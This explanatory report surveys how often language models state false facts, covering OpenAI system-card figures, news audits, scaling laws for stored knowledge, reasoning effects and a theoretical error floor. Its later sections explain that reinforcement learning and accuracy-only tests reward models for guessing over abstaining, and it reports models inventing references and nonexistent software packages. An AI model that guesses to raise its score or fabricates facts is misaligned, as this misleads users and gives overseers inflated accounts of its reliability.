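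The two kinds of failure overlap, because an invented paper cannot support a claim. Subtracting the reference failures from the total leaves the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. Search removed most of GPT-5.2's fake references but barely changed this share, which was 47% without search and 46% with it. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 45% to 23% with search. Fan and colleagues point to two likely causes. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from a link. Claude also cited encyclopedic sources more often, while GPT more often cited the papers themselves.

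The grader is less reliable on this type of failure. On just over 120 claims that two postgraduates had labelled, it agreed with their consensus 97% of the time about references but 88% about content.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues compared obscure but real artworks and papers with made-up ones. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a model has seen some trace of an obscure paper, enough to attempt an answer but not enough to get it right. If so, tests built on fictitious items will make models look more cautious than they are with real but little-known subjects.

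### ChatGPT conversations

Laboratories can measure something outsiders can't, which is how often their models err in conversations with actual users. OpenAI has published such measurements since GPT-5. A grader model extracts the factual claims from each response and checks them. The system card that OpenAI published for GPT-5 in August 2025 has the fullest set of figures, for ChatGPT traffic with browsing switched on:

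| Model | False claims | Responses with a major false claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

GPT-5 thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, made about a third as many false claims as o3, and its responses contained a major error less than a quarter as often. The number of correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. GPT-5 main, the version without reasoning, improved less over GPT-4o and also made fewer correct claims.

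For later releases, OpenAI has published relative figures. In its December 2025 launch post for GPT-5.2, it reported that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 on a set of ChatGPT queries. From GPT-5.4 on, it has used conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. In March 2026 it found that GPT-5.4's claims on these conversations were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its responses 18% less likely to contain an error. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.5 in April were 23% and 3%.

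OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made "slightly fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.5. It also introduces a second measure, whether the model repeats the specific error that the user flagged, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so significantly less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and again repeated fewer flagged ones. These gains were largest when the model answered quickly with little reasoning.

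OpenAI also has a method that uses ordinary conversations instead of flagged ones. It removes the last reply from past conversations, has the new model write a replacement and uses a grader to label the result. One label is "fabricated facts", which is narrower than factual error because it belongs to a set of tests for deception. GPT-5.5 received this label more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI describes the overall rate as very low and the grader for this label as less precise than others. When OpenAI compared simulated and actual rates for GPT-5.5 across its misalignment labels, the typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.5, an error large enough that it could hide the improvement from a whole model generation.

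### From false claims to faulty responses

Error rates per claim and per response have improved by such different amounts that forecasters have to choose which one to predict. If a response makes *n* independent claims, each with a small probability *e* of being false, the probability that it contains at least one false claim is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This depends mostly on *e* × *n*, the average number of false claims per response, which can stay almost the same if a model's claims become more reliable but it also makes more of them.

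If the claim-level error rate falls by 23%, from 5% to 3.85%, while the number of claims per response rises from 8 to 10, the expected number of false claims per response only falls from 0.40 to 0.385. The share of responses with at least one false claim then falls by about 3.5%, from 33.7% to 32.5%, which is close to the 3% fall that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5.

For GPT-5.4, a 33% cut in the claim-level rate from the same starting point would lower the response-level rate by 29% if length didn't change. OpenAI reported an 18% drop, which fits if responses grew from 8 claims to about 9.5.

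OpenAI described GPT-5.4's claims as 33% less likely to be false, but GPT-5.5's as 23% more likely to be correct. Taken literally, the second phrase means that at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a 23% increase cannot take the share above 100%, and that at least 19% were false. That error rate is possible on conversations chosen for their errors, but given the wording of the earlier announcement, the more natural reading seems to be that false claims fell by 23%.

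The formula also overstates the response-level rate, because false claims are not independent. A model that has little information about an obscure person is likely to get several facts wrong in the same answer, while an answer about a famous person may contain no errors. Later claims also build on earlier ones. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation.

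Suppose each answer makes ten claims, and 5% of all claims are false. If the errors are spread at random, 40% of answers contain at least one. If the errors all fall in one in every ten answers, and half the claims in those answers are false, only 10% of answers contain an error. Real conversations lie somewhere between these cases. When some answers are harder than others, applying the formula to the average error rate always overestimates the share of answers with an error, because the formula's result rises more slowly as *e* increases.

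In the GPT-5 figures, the measured response-level error rates are lower than they would be if errors were independent. With 12.7% of claims wrong and about 8.8 claims per response, o3 would have an error in 70% of its responses if errors were independent. The equivalent figure for GPT-5 thinking is 29%. OpenAI measured 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for GPT-5 thinking. Errors clustering in the same responses probably explains some of the difference, but the chart can't show how much because the measured response rates count only major errors, while the claim-level rates count all errors.

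Clustering is another possible explanation for claim-level gains that barely lower the response-level error rate. In the example with one bad answer in ten, suppose a new model halves the number of false claims in bad answers. The claim-level rate also halves, but 94% of the bad answers still contain at least one error, so the response-level rate falls only from 10% to 9.4%, even if answer length doesn't change. Readers who correct individual claims would therefore benefit much more than readers who discard any answer containing an error.

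### Why the gains do not multiply

If the percentages in OpenAI's announcements could be chained into one series, claim-level errors would have almost halved in the four and a half months after GPT-5.2. False claims fell by 33% with GPT-5.4 and by 23% with GPT-5.5, if the 23% is a cut, and 0.67 × 0.77 is about 0.52. Response-level errors would have fallen by only a fifth, since 0.82 × 0.97 is about 0.80. A bolder forecaster might start from the 4.8% for GPT-5 thinking and apply every later percentage to it.

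The 4.8% starting point doesn't match the rest of the chain because it counts major errors in ChatGPT traffic with browsing, while the GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 figures count any error in flagged conversations. The flagged conversations are also error-prone by design, so the relative improvement on them may not match the improvement on ordinary conversations.

The flagged set favours newer models because it consists of conversations in which earlier models failed. It under-represents a new model's weaknesses, which users have not yet had a chance to flag. The test for repeated errors is also biased, because a model that gets a question wrong one time in three will usually get it right on a second attempt after a user flags the wrong answer. A fall in repeated errors is therefore meaningful only when the new model is compared with an older model that has also had a second attempt.

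The baseline can change between two announcements even when its name stays the same. OpenAI's cards note that figures for older models come from recent versions of those models. Scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's health test, have also changed between announcements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 a score of 62.6% in March, with answers averaging 3,311 characters. Seven weeks later, OpenAI had updated the test and recomputed the scores, and GPT-5.4 scored 55.7 with answers of 2,275 characters. GPT-5.2's score fell less, so the gap between the two models grew from under 1 point to 5 points. HealthBench measures the quality of health answers, not just factual errors, but a chain of hallucination rates also assumes that a model's score in one card carries over to the next.

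OpenAI changed the hallucination rates in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the launch, according to archived copies compared by Fortune (2026). In the early afternoon, the post listed rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By 5:20 p.m. it listed 2% and 9.4%, which increased the apparent improvement from one model to the next from 66% to 79%, or from about one and a half halvings to more than two. OpenAI went on changing the figures afterwards. It told Fortune that it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available models' performance.

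Each of these comparisons can still be sound on its own. OpenAI found fewer errors in every release it compared, with reductions ranging from a few percent to more than three-quarters. To estimate an average rate of decline, a forecaster would need several generations of models measured on the same conversations by the same grader.

### Audits of news answers

Outside auditors also repeat their tests, and they test the chatbots that the public uses. In February 2025 the BBC published a study in which its journalists found significant problems in 51% of chatbot answers to questions about the news. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, extended the study to 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Their journalists judged about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found at least one significant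 problem in 45%, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%.

The first study covered only the BBC and the second covered many languages and newsrooms, so the fall from 51% to 45% does not show a trend. The BBC's own results did improve somewhat between the two rounds. The 20% rate of major accuracy problems is about four times the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5 thinking. Both figures can be right, because news changes quickly, the news study counted outdated answers as inaccurate, and people rather than a grader model judged its answers.

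NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that error rates rose instead. It gives ten leading chatbots prompts based on false claims circulating online, and writes some of the prompts as a person spreading disinformation would. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 18% of cases in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard linked to the arrival of web search and the unreliable pages it turns up.

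Among the prompts that the chatbots answered, the share repeating the false claim rose from about 26% to 35%. If they had stopped declining prompts but been wrong only as often as before when they answered, the share across all prompts would have risen only to 26%. So roughly half of the overall increase came from answering more often and half from being wrong more often when they answered, unless the prompts they used to decline were also the hardest ones.

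## Do larger models and longer reasoning reduce factual errors?

Larger models store more facts, and the relationship is regular enough to express as a formula. Whether they also make fewer false statements depends on how often they guess, which size affects much less. Longer reasoning helps a model retrieve facts it has stored, but in 2025 two of OpenAI's reasoning models made more errors than the one before them.

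### How much a model can store

A model's *parameters* are the numbers that training adjusts. Everything the model remembers has to fit in them, and each fact takes up a measurable amount of room. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people whose birthdays could fall on any of 28 days in 12 months of 200 years. That makes 67,200 possible dates, so one birthday carries about 16 bits of information, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice.

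Allen-Zhu and Li trained models only on made-up biographies and compared the amount of information each model learned with its number of parameters. After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter, so a birthday takes up about eight parameters. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

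Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern and so can be predicted only from memory. As they added more strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity. Doubling the precision of each parameter raised capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

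By either estimate, a model with hundreds of billions of parameters can store far more than an encyclopedia contains. It still gets facts wrong, partly because it needs many exposures to a fact to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit per parameter when each appeared 100 times. A large collection of web pages might mention the capital of the United States a million times, but the birthday of a minor official once or never.

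Junk in the training text reduces a model's capacity for useful facts. When seven-eighths of the text was junk, that capacity fell by a factor of 20 if models saw each useful fact 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 if they saw it 1,000 times. Putting a special marker before the useful text, similar to the site name on a web page, reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Developers can therefore improve recall without a larger model by repeating good sources or labelling them.

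### Two fitted laws

Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that, within one family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of model size. Two 2026 studies extend this finding to many families, and one also accounts for how common the topic is.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references existed and were relevant. They fitted this law to 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

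quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

*P* is the number of parameters in billions, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in training data. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. This form is based on the idea that a model stores more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts interfere with one another. Facts that appear often in training data leave a stronger signal, and larger models have less interference.

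One of their rarest topics, preventing school dropout in rural areas, has 32 works. A score of 0.90 requires the expression in brackets to equal ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.20. With *S* = 32, the topic contributes 0.46 × 1.51, or 0.69. So log₁₀ *P* = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69)/1.48 ≈ 4.52, and *P* is about 33,000 billion parameters, or 33 trillion. Smith and colleagues give about 50 trillion, and rounding the coefficients doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are far outside the range they fitted.

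For climate change, with about 1.2 million works, the same calculation gives 1.3 trillion parameters. That agrees fairly well with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, which has 1.6 trillion and scored 0.90 on climate change. It scored only 0.43 on rural school dropout, where the formula predicts 0.56. In general, a model needs about twice as many parameters to offset each tenfold drop in the number of works on a topic.

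The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model's correct references were typically to less-cited work. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, gave nine references on political science, and eight of them were the same 1971 book listed with different years.

Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in the scores. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, probably because of their training. References are only one kind of fact. Smith also co-founded the service that checked them. The other four researchers tested that service against human raters, who agreed with it 94% of the time and never found that it had accepted a fabricated reference as real.

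Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, from common knowledge to the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy followed a simpler law, in which *N* is the number of parameters in billions and the constant follows from the size estimates that Li publishes:

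accuracy ≈ 0.24 + 0.159 log₁₀ *N*

A tenfold increase in parameters thus adds about 16 percentage points, and doubling them adds about 5. The gain depends heavily on the tier. A tenfold increase adds 30 points in the fourth tier, 8 in the sixth and 2 in the seventh. It adds only 7 in the first, where even small models already answer most questions correctly.

Size explains 91% of the variation in Li's scores, partly because of how Li chose the questions. Li dropped any question that a smaller reference model answered correctly and a larger one failed, which removed about 15% of the candidates. SimpleQA had no such filter, and size still explains 90% of the variation in the scores that developers have published for ten open models.

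Both studies also covered *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Li found that the total number of parameters predicts these models' factual knowledge better than the number in use at any moment, and Smith and colleagues' results support this. A developer can therefore add knowledge to a model without using much more computation for each answer.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

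A model may have stored a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to separate failures to store a fact from failures to recall it. One fact was that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

To test whether it has stored a fact, the model is given the Wikipedia text that leads up to the fact and has to continue the passage or answer a question about it. The fact counts as stored if the model is right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, the model has to answer four questions without the passage. If the fact is that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, two differently worded questions ask where Oasis first played, and two ask which band first played at the Boardwalk. The fact counts as recalled if the model is right more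 than half the time on all four.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had neither stored nor could work out fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not improve as much, and a growing share of the remaining failures involved facts that the model had stored. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

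Poor recall affects rare facts most. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. It could recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited.

Part of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored after one success out of two but as recalled only after four out of four. The Wikipedia passage may also help a model guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, but on Li's most obscure tier the best models answer only 22% to 28% of questions correctly, so there are many facts that even the largest models may never have stored.

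Reasoning recovers many of the facts a model has stored but cannot recall directly. Models built for reasoning got 40% to 65% of these facts right when they reasoned, but no more than a fifth of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest, adding 20 points for Gemini 3 Pro on rare facts and 11 on popular ones. None of the questions needs several steps of logic, so Calderon and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly helps the model recall facts it has already stored.

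### Error rates against model size

Larger models should make fewer errors if they have learned more facts and guess no more often. Artificial Analysis plots accuracy and the AA hallucination rate against parameter count for open models, and accuracy correlates with size far more strongly than the hallucination rate does. When the test launched in November 2025, the large Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate open models. But Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2, because Llama's hallucination rate was only 51%. Even the tiny LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates, because it rarely guesses.

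Within one developer's model line, where training is more similar, larger models usually make fewer errors, as HalluHard found for both GPT-5 and Claude. How much size helps also depends on the kind of error. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open models on 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in a stream of any length with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a plausible software package that nobody had published. A model should point out the problem, and writing the code anyway counts as a hallucination.

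| Model size | Impossible tasks | Plausible but nonexistent things | Of these, JavaScript and Rust packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 billion | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Size helps much less with invented package names than with impossible tasks, probably because textbooks explain why certain tasks are impossible, while no text lists all the packages that don't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study at 671 billion parameters, wrote installation steps, configuration options and a security tip for a nonexistent package called dotenv-vault-lite. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the package as real. Such errors are dangerous because an attacker can register the invented name and publish malicious code under it.

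The table exaggerates the effect of size, because the four smallest models date from 2023 or 2024 and the five largest from 2025 or 2026. Comparing models from the same family is a fairer test, but the results differ. Qwen2.5-Coder's overall error rate fell from 69% at 7 billion parameters to 37% at 32 billion. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss was 46% at both 20 billion and 120 billion, though the larger version uses only about 1.4 times as many parameters for each word.

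The wording of the request also mattered. Models hallucinated on 64% of requests for an example for internal documentation, but on 43% of requests from someone learning the language. A request to use something implies that it exists, which may be one reason why HalluHard found models fairly willing to abstain when it instead asked short questions about made-up artworks and papers.

### Do errors multiply faster in larger models?

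Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that one false statement leads to further ones faster in larger models, making them less reliable in that respect. The study covers three families of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models write long answers, and Claude uses web search to label each claim as supported or unsupported.

Chakrabarti mainly measures how much the rate of unsupported claims rises from the start of an answer to the end, relative to the starting rate. On one set of prompts, this rise was 14% for the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and 153% for the largest, with 32 billion. But the large model was more accurate throughout. Its rate of unsupported claims rose from 11% to about 28%, while the small model's rose from 63% to about 72%. The large model's relative rise is so big mainly because its starting rate is so low. In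 percentage points, the 4-billion-parameter model had the largest rise.

The evidence that errors lead to more errors has a similar problem. The table shows how often a claim is unsupported when it follows a supported claim and when it follows an unsupported one, in answers that contain both kinds. The last column, calculated from Chakrabarti's figures, compares odds instead of percentages.

| Qwen3 model | After a supported claim | After an unsupported claim | Ratio | Odds ratio |
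|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 1.4 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 2.3 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 2.4 |

Both error rates fall as the models grow, but the rate after a supported claim falls faster, so the ratio rises. The smallest model's ratio could not exceed 1.35, because its error rate after a supported claim is already 74% and no rate can exceed 100%. Odds have no upper limit, and the odds ratio grows between the two smallest models and then barely changes. A forecaster can conclude that errors cluster in models of every size, but has little reason to expect clustering to keep getting worse as models grow.

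Clustering also doesn't prove that the first error causes the next, because a model may have reached a part of the topic it knows badly. Chakrabarti tested causation by having a larger model from the same family score each candidate word as the smaller one wrote. Where the two models diverged sharply, the method made words with unusual disagreement less likely while keeping the average disagreement the same. This removed 35% to 74% of the later unsupported claims in six models.

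The result shows that many errors after the first are avoidable. It is weaker evidence about what causes them, because the larger model's knowledge guides the choice of words and may prevent errors unrelated to the first one. Chakrabarti presents the reduction in errors as an upper limit for methods that don't use a larger model. The models also ran without reasoning, and no human checked a sample of Claude's labels.

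### When reasoning models made more errors

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, reported a reversal on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that OpenAI designed to elicit hallucinations:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI expected a worse result from o4-mini because smaller models contain less world knowledge. More surprisingly, o3 gave more correct answers than o1 but also hallucinated twice as often. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both correct and false, and called for more research into the cause.

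The figures fit that explanation. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37 of every 100 questions unanswered and o3 left only 8. With those 29 extra attempts, o3 gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. The share of attempted answers that were wrong rose from 25% to 36%, as one would expect if o3 answered questions at lower confidence than o1 did.

Reinforcement learning may explain why o3 started to guess more. In this training, a model tries many solutions and developers reward the ones that succeed. If a correct final answer earns a reward and a wrong answer earns no less than an abstention, guessing can raise the model's reward but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues make this argument about tests and post-training in general. It is a plausible explanation for o3, but the PersonQA figures can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effects of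 other changes between the two models.

Later models showed that reasoning doesn't have to raise the error rate. GPT-5 thinking made far fewer false claims than o3 in ChatGPT conversations, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave far fewer wrong answers than o4-mini on SimpleQA, mostly because it abstained more often. But GPT-5.5 again tended to guess, and its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was almost the same as o3's.

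Li compared the same model with reasoning on and off in 30 pairs and found a modest average benefit. Reasoning raised accuracy in 18 pairs, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. Results ranged from a gain of 17 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a loss of 11 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li attributes the loss largely to more frequent refusals. The gains were largest on moderately obscure facts and disappeared on the most obscure ones, as one would expect from Calderon and colleagues' account.

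More reasoning can also leave the user with no answer. In the code study, MiniMax-M3 had the lowest hallucination rate of the 17 models, but on 28 of 361 requests it used its full budget of 16,384 tokens before answering. With eight times the budget, it still failed to answer five of them.

### What drives the trend over time

Successive model generations differ in size, training compute, methods and post-training all at once, so we can't tell from a falling error rate alone which of these caused it. The studies above only partly separate their effects.

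**Parameter count** has the best-measured effect. Accuracy on Li's questions rises about 16 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. This is hard to apply to the leading closed models because their developers don't publish sizes. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. But Li inferred this size from the model's accuracy, so it isn't independent evidence that size caused the accuracy.

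Algorithmic progress has added little to the knowledge that models of a given size store. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Some researchers estimate that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every three and a half months, which would imply a rise of 1.29 points a month. Reasoning tests do improve that quickly, with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rising by about 2 points a month at a given size. Applying that pace to closed-book questions would greatly overestimate how fast small models improve. However, the data cover only open models, and the top of the interval allows a gain of about 4 points a year.

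**Training compute** has the hardest effect to isolate, because developers usually spend more of it on larger models and more text at the same time. None of these studies varies total compute while holding everything else constant. The closest evidence is from the made-up biographies, where a model of fixed size could store twice as much after seeing each fact ten times as often. This suggests that extra training on the same facts helps, but with diminishing returns.

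**Post-training** can change error rates fastest, judging by how much hallucination rates swing between neighbouring releases, and it may help a model recall what it has stored. It can also make a model look less knowledgeable than it is. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of Li's questions correctly, Opus 4.7 answered 67.6% and Opus 4.8 answered 61.9%. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that Opus had shrunk to less than a fifth of its size in two releases. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals, since the score gives no credit for abstaining, and most of the decline disappears when wrong answers carry a small penalty.

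## Is there a floor below which the error rate cannot fall?

No known theorem sets a useful lower limit on the share of wrong answers from a finished chatbot. The best-known result gives a limit for a model fresh from pretraining, and that limit depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. A model can get below it by abstaining. There will therefore always be some facts that models don't know, but post-training largely determines how often they answer wrongly in those cases.

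### Writing valid text and recognising it

Kalai and colleagues begin by assuming, for simplicity, that the training text contains no errors and that every plausible text is either valid or an error. They link generating valid text to a yes-or-no test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test's examples come from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. If there are |*E*| possible errors, the model labels a text valid when it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|. With |*V*| as the number of valid texts, the two error rates obey this inequality:

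generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to texts above the threshold and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The proof covers both ways of failing the test. Suppose the model labels an error as valid. That error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model generates it with more than twice that probability, above 1/|*E*|. Now suppose the model labels some valid texts as errors, and these make up 10% of the training distribution and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model also gives about 10% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Valid texts account for little of that, at most |*V*|/|*E*|, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less. The rest of the 10% goes to errors, and is again about twice the 5% of the test that the model mislabeled.

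Pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training tends to remove the gap. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning.

### The birthday example

The inequality matters most for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, which a model can learn only by reading it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved the first limit for such facts, and the 2025 paper extended it to cover questions and abstentions.

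Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. The *singleton rate* is then 20%. Deleting a statement at random would have a one-in-five chance of removing that person's birthday from the text. By the same logic, which goes back to Alan Turing, a new statement from the same source has about a one-in-five chance of giving a birthday that is missing from the training text. The model can only guess such a birthday and will be wrong 364 times out of 365, so its overall error rate is about 20% × 364/365, or just under 20%.

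The exact theorem subtracts some corrections. With *s* as the singleton rate and *N* as the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

The 2 is the number of valid responses, which are the right date and "I don't know". For 100 million statements, the corrections before δ are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the lower limit on a calibrated model's error rate is 18.0%. For 1 million statements, it would be under 8%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that comes close to the limit, with an error rate of at most 20.1% in the 100-million-statement example. The singleton rate is therefore close to the lowest error rate that a calibrated model can achieve on such facts.

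The floor does not predict every model's error rate, because models also err for other reasons. Most scholarly references appear several times in training text, yet models often invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores facts less reliably than a database. Other errors come from a poor method and disappear with a better one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

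In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns studied how singleton rate, miscalibration and errors vary together, and Kalai and colleagues regard the results as largely confirming the theory. *Innovation* (2026) shows that the 2023 version of the limit depends on an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are. Without that assumption, the limit becomes meaningless once the training text is large enough. The paper proposes a replacement that doesn't need the assumption, in which errors rise in proportion to how often a model generates statements absent from its training text.

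A bigger difficulty for forecasters is that the theorem assumes users' questions cover the same things in the same proportions as the training text. Tests such as AA-Omniscience are designed to cover obscure facts, so even a known singleton rate would not give the minimum error rate on them.

### How abstaining removes the limit

The theorem allows a model to make no errors if it is miscalibrated. Suppose the training text in the birthday example always gives a date. A model that recites the birthdays it has seen and answers "I don't know" for the remaining 20% makes no errors. But the training text never contains that answer, so δ is 20%. The lower limit on the error rate is then 20% minus 20%, minus the small corrections, which is no higher than zero.

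Here, a model is "calibrated" if it reproduces the proportions of its training text, a narrower meaning than the word has in discussions of confidence. A model that abstains when unsure is not calibrated in this sense, even if it judges its own confidence perfectly.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a calibrated model abstains as often as the text does, not necessarily when it lacks the fact. Making it abstain at the right times takes post-training or some other change. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers from a database and a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it can do little of what a chatbot does.

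A model doesn't need to be large to detect which questions it can't answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a small model that has learned no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

### When guessing pays

Even if models can avoid these errors by abstaining, they still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame tests that score only accuracy, because on such tests a guess can raise the score but can't lower it.

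Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*), which is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | +0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
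| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| **Answer if above** | **0%** | **50%** | **75%** | **90%** |

If a wrong answer scores no worse than an abstention, even guessing a birthday at random raises a model's expected score. Of ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score an abstention below a fair answer that contains errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive to guess is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a point on average. On open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some information about the answer.

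Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models the SimpleQA questions in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the latest version of the work, published in *Nature* in April. They then added a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if it finds that the answers disagree. The wrong-answer shares below are accuracy minus the published net scores.

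| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two-thirds, but every model lost accuracy, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Most of the remaining wrong answers are ones the model gave twice, so this method cannot catch them no matter how strong the incentive.

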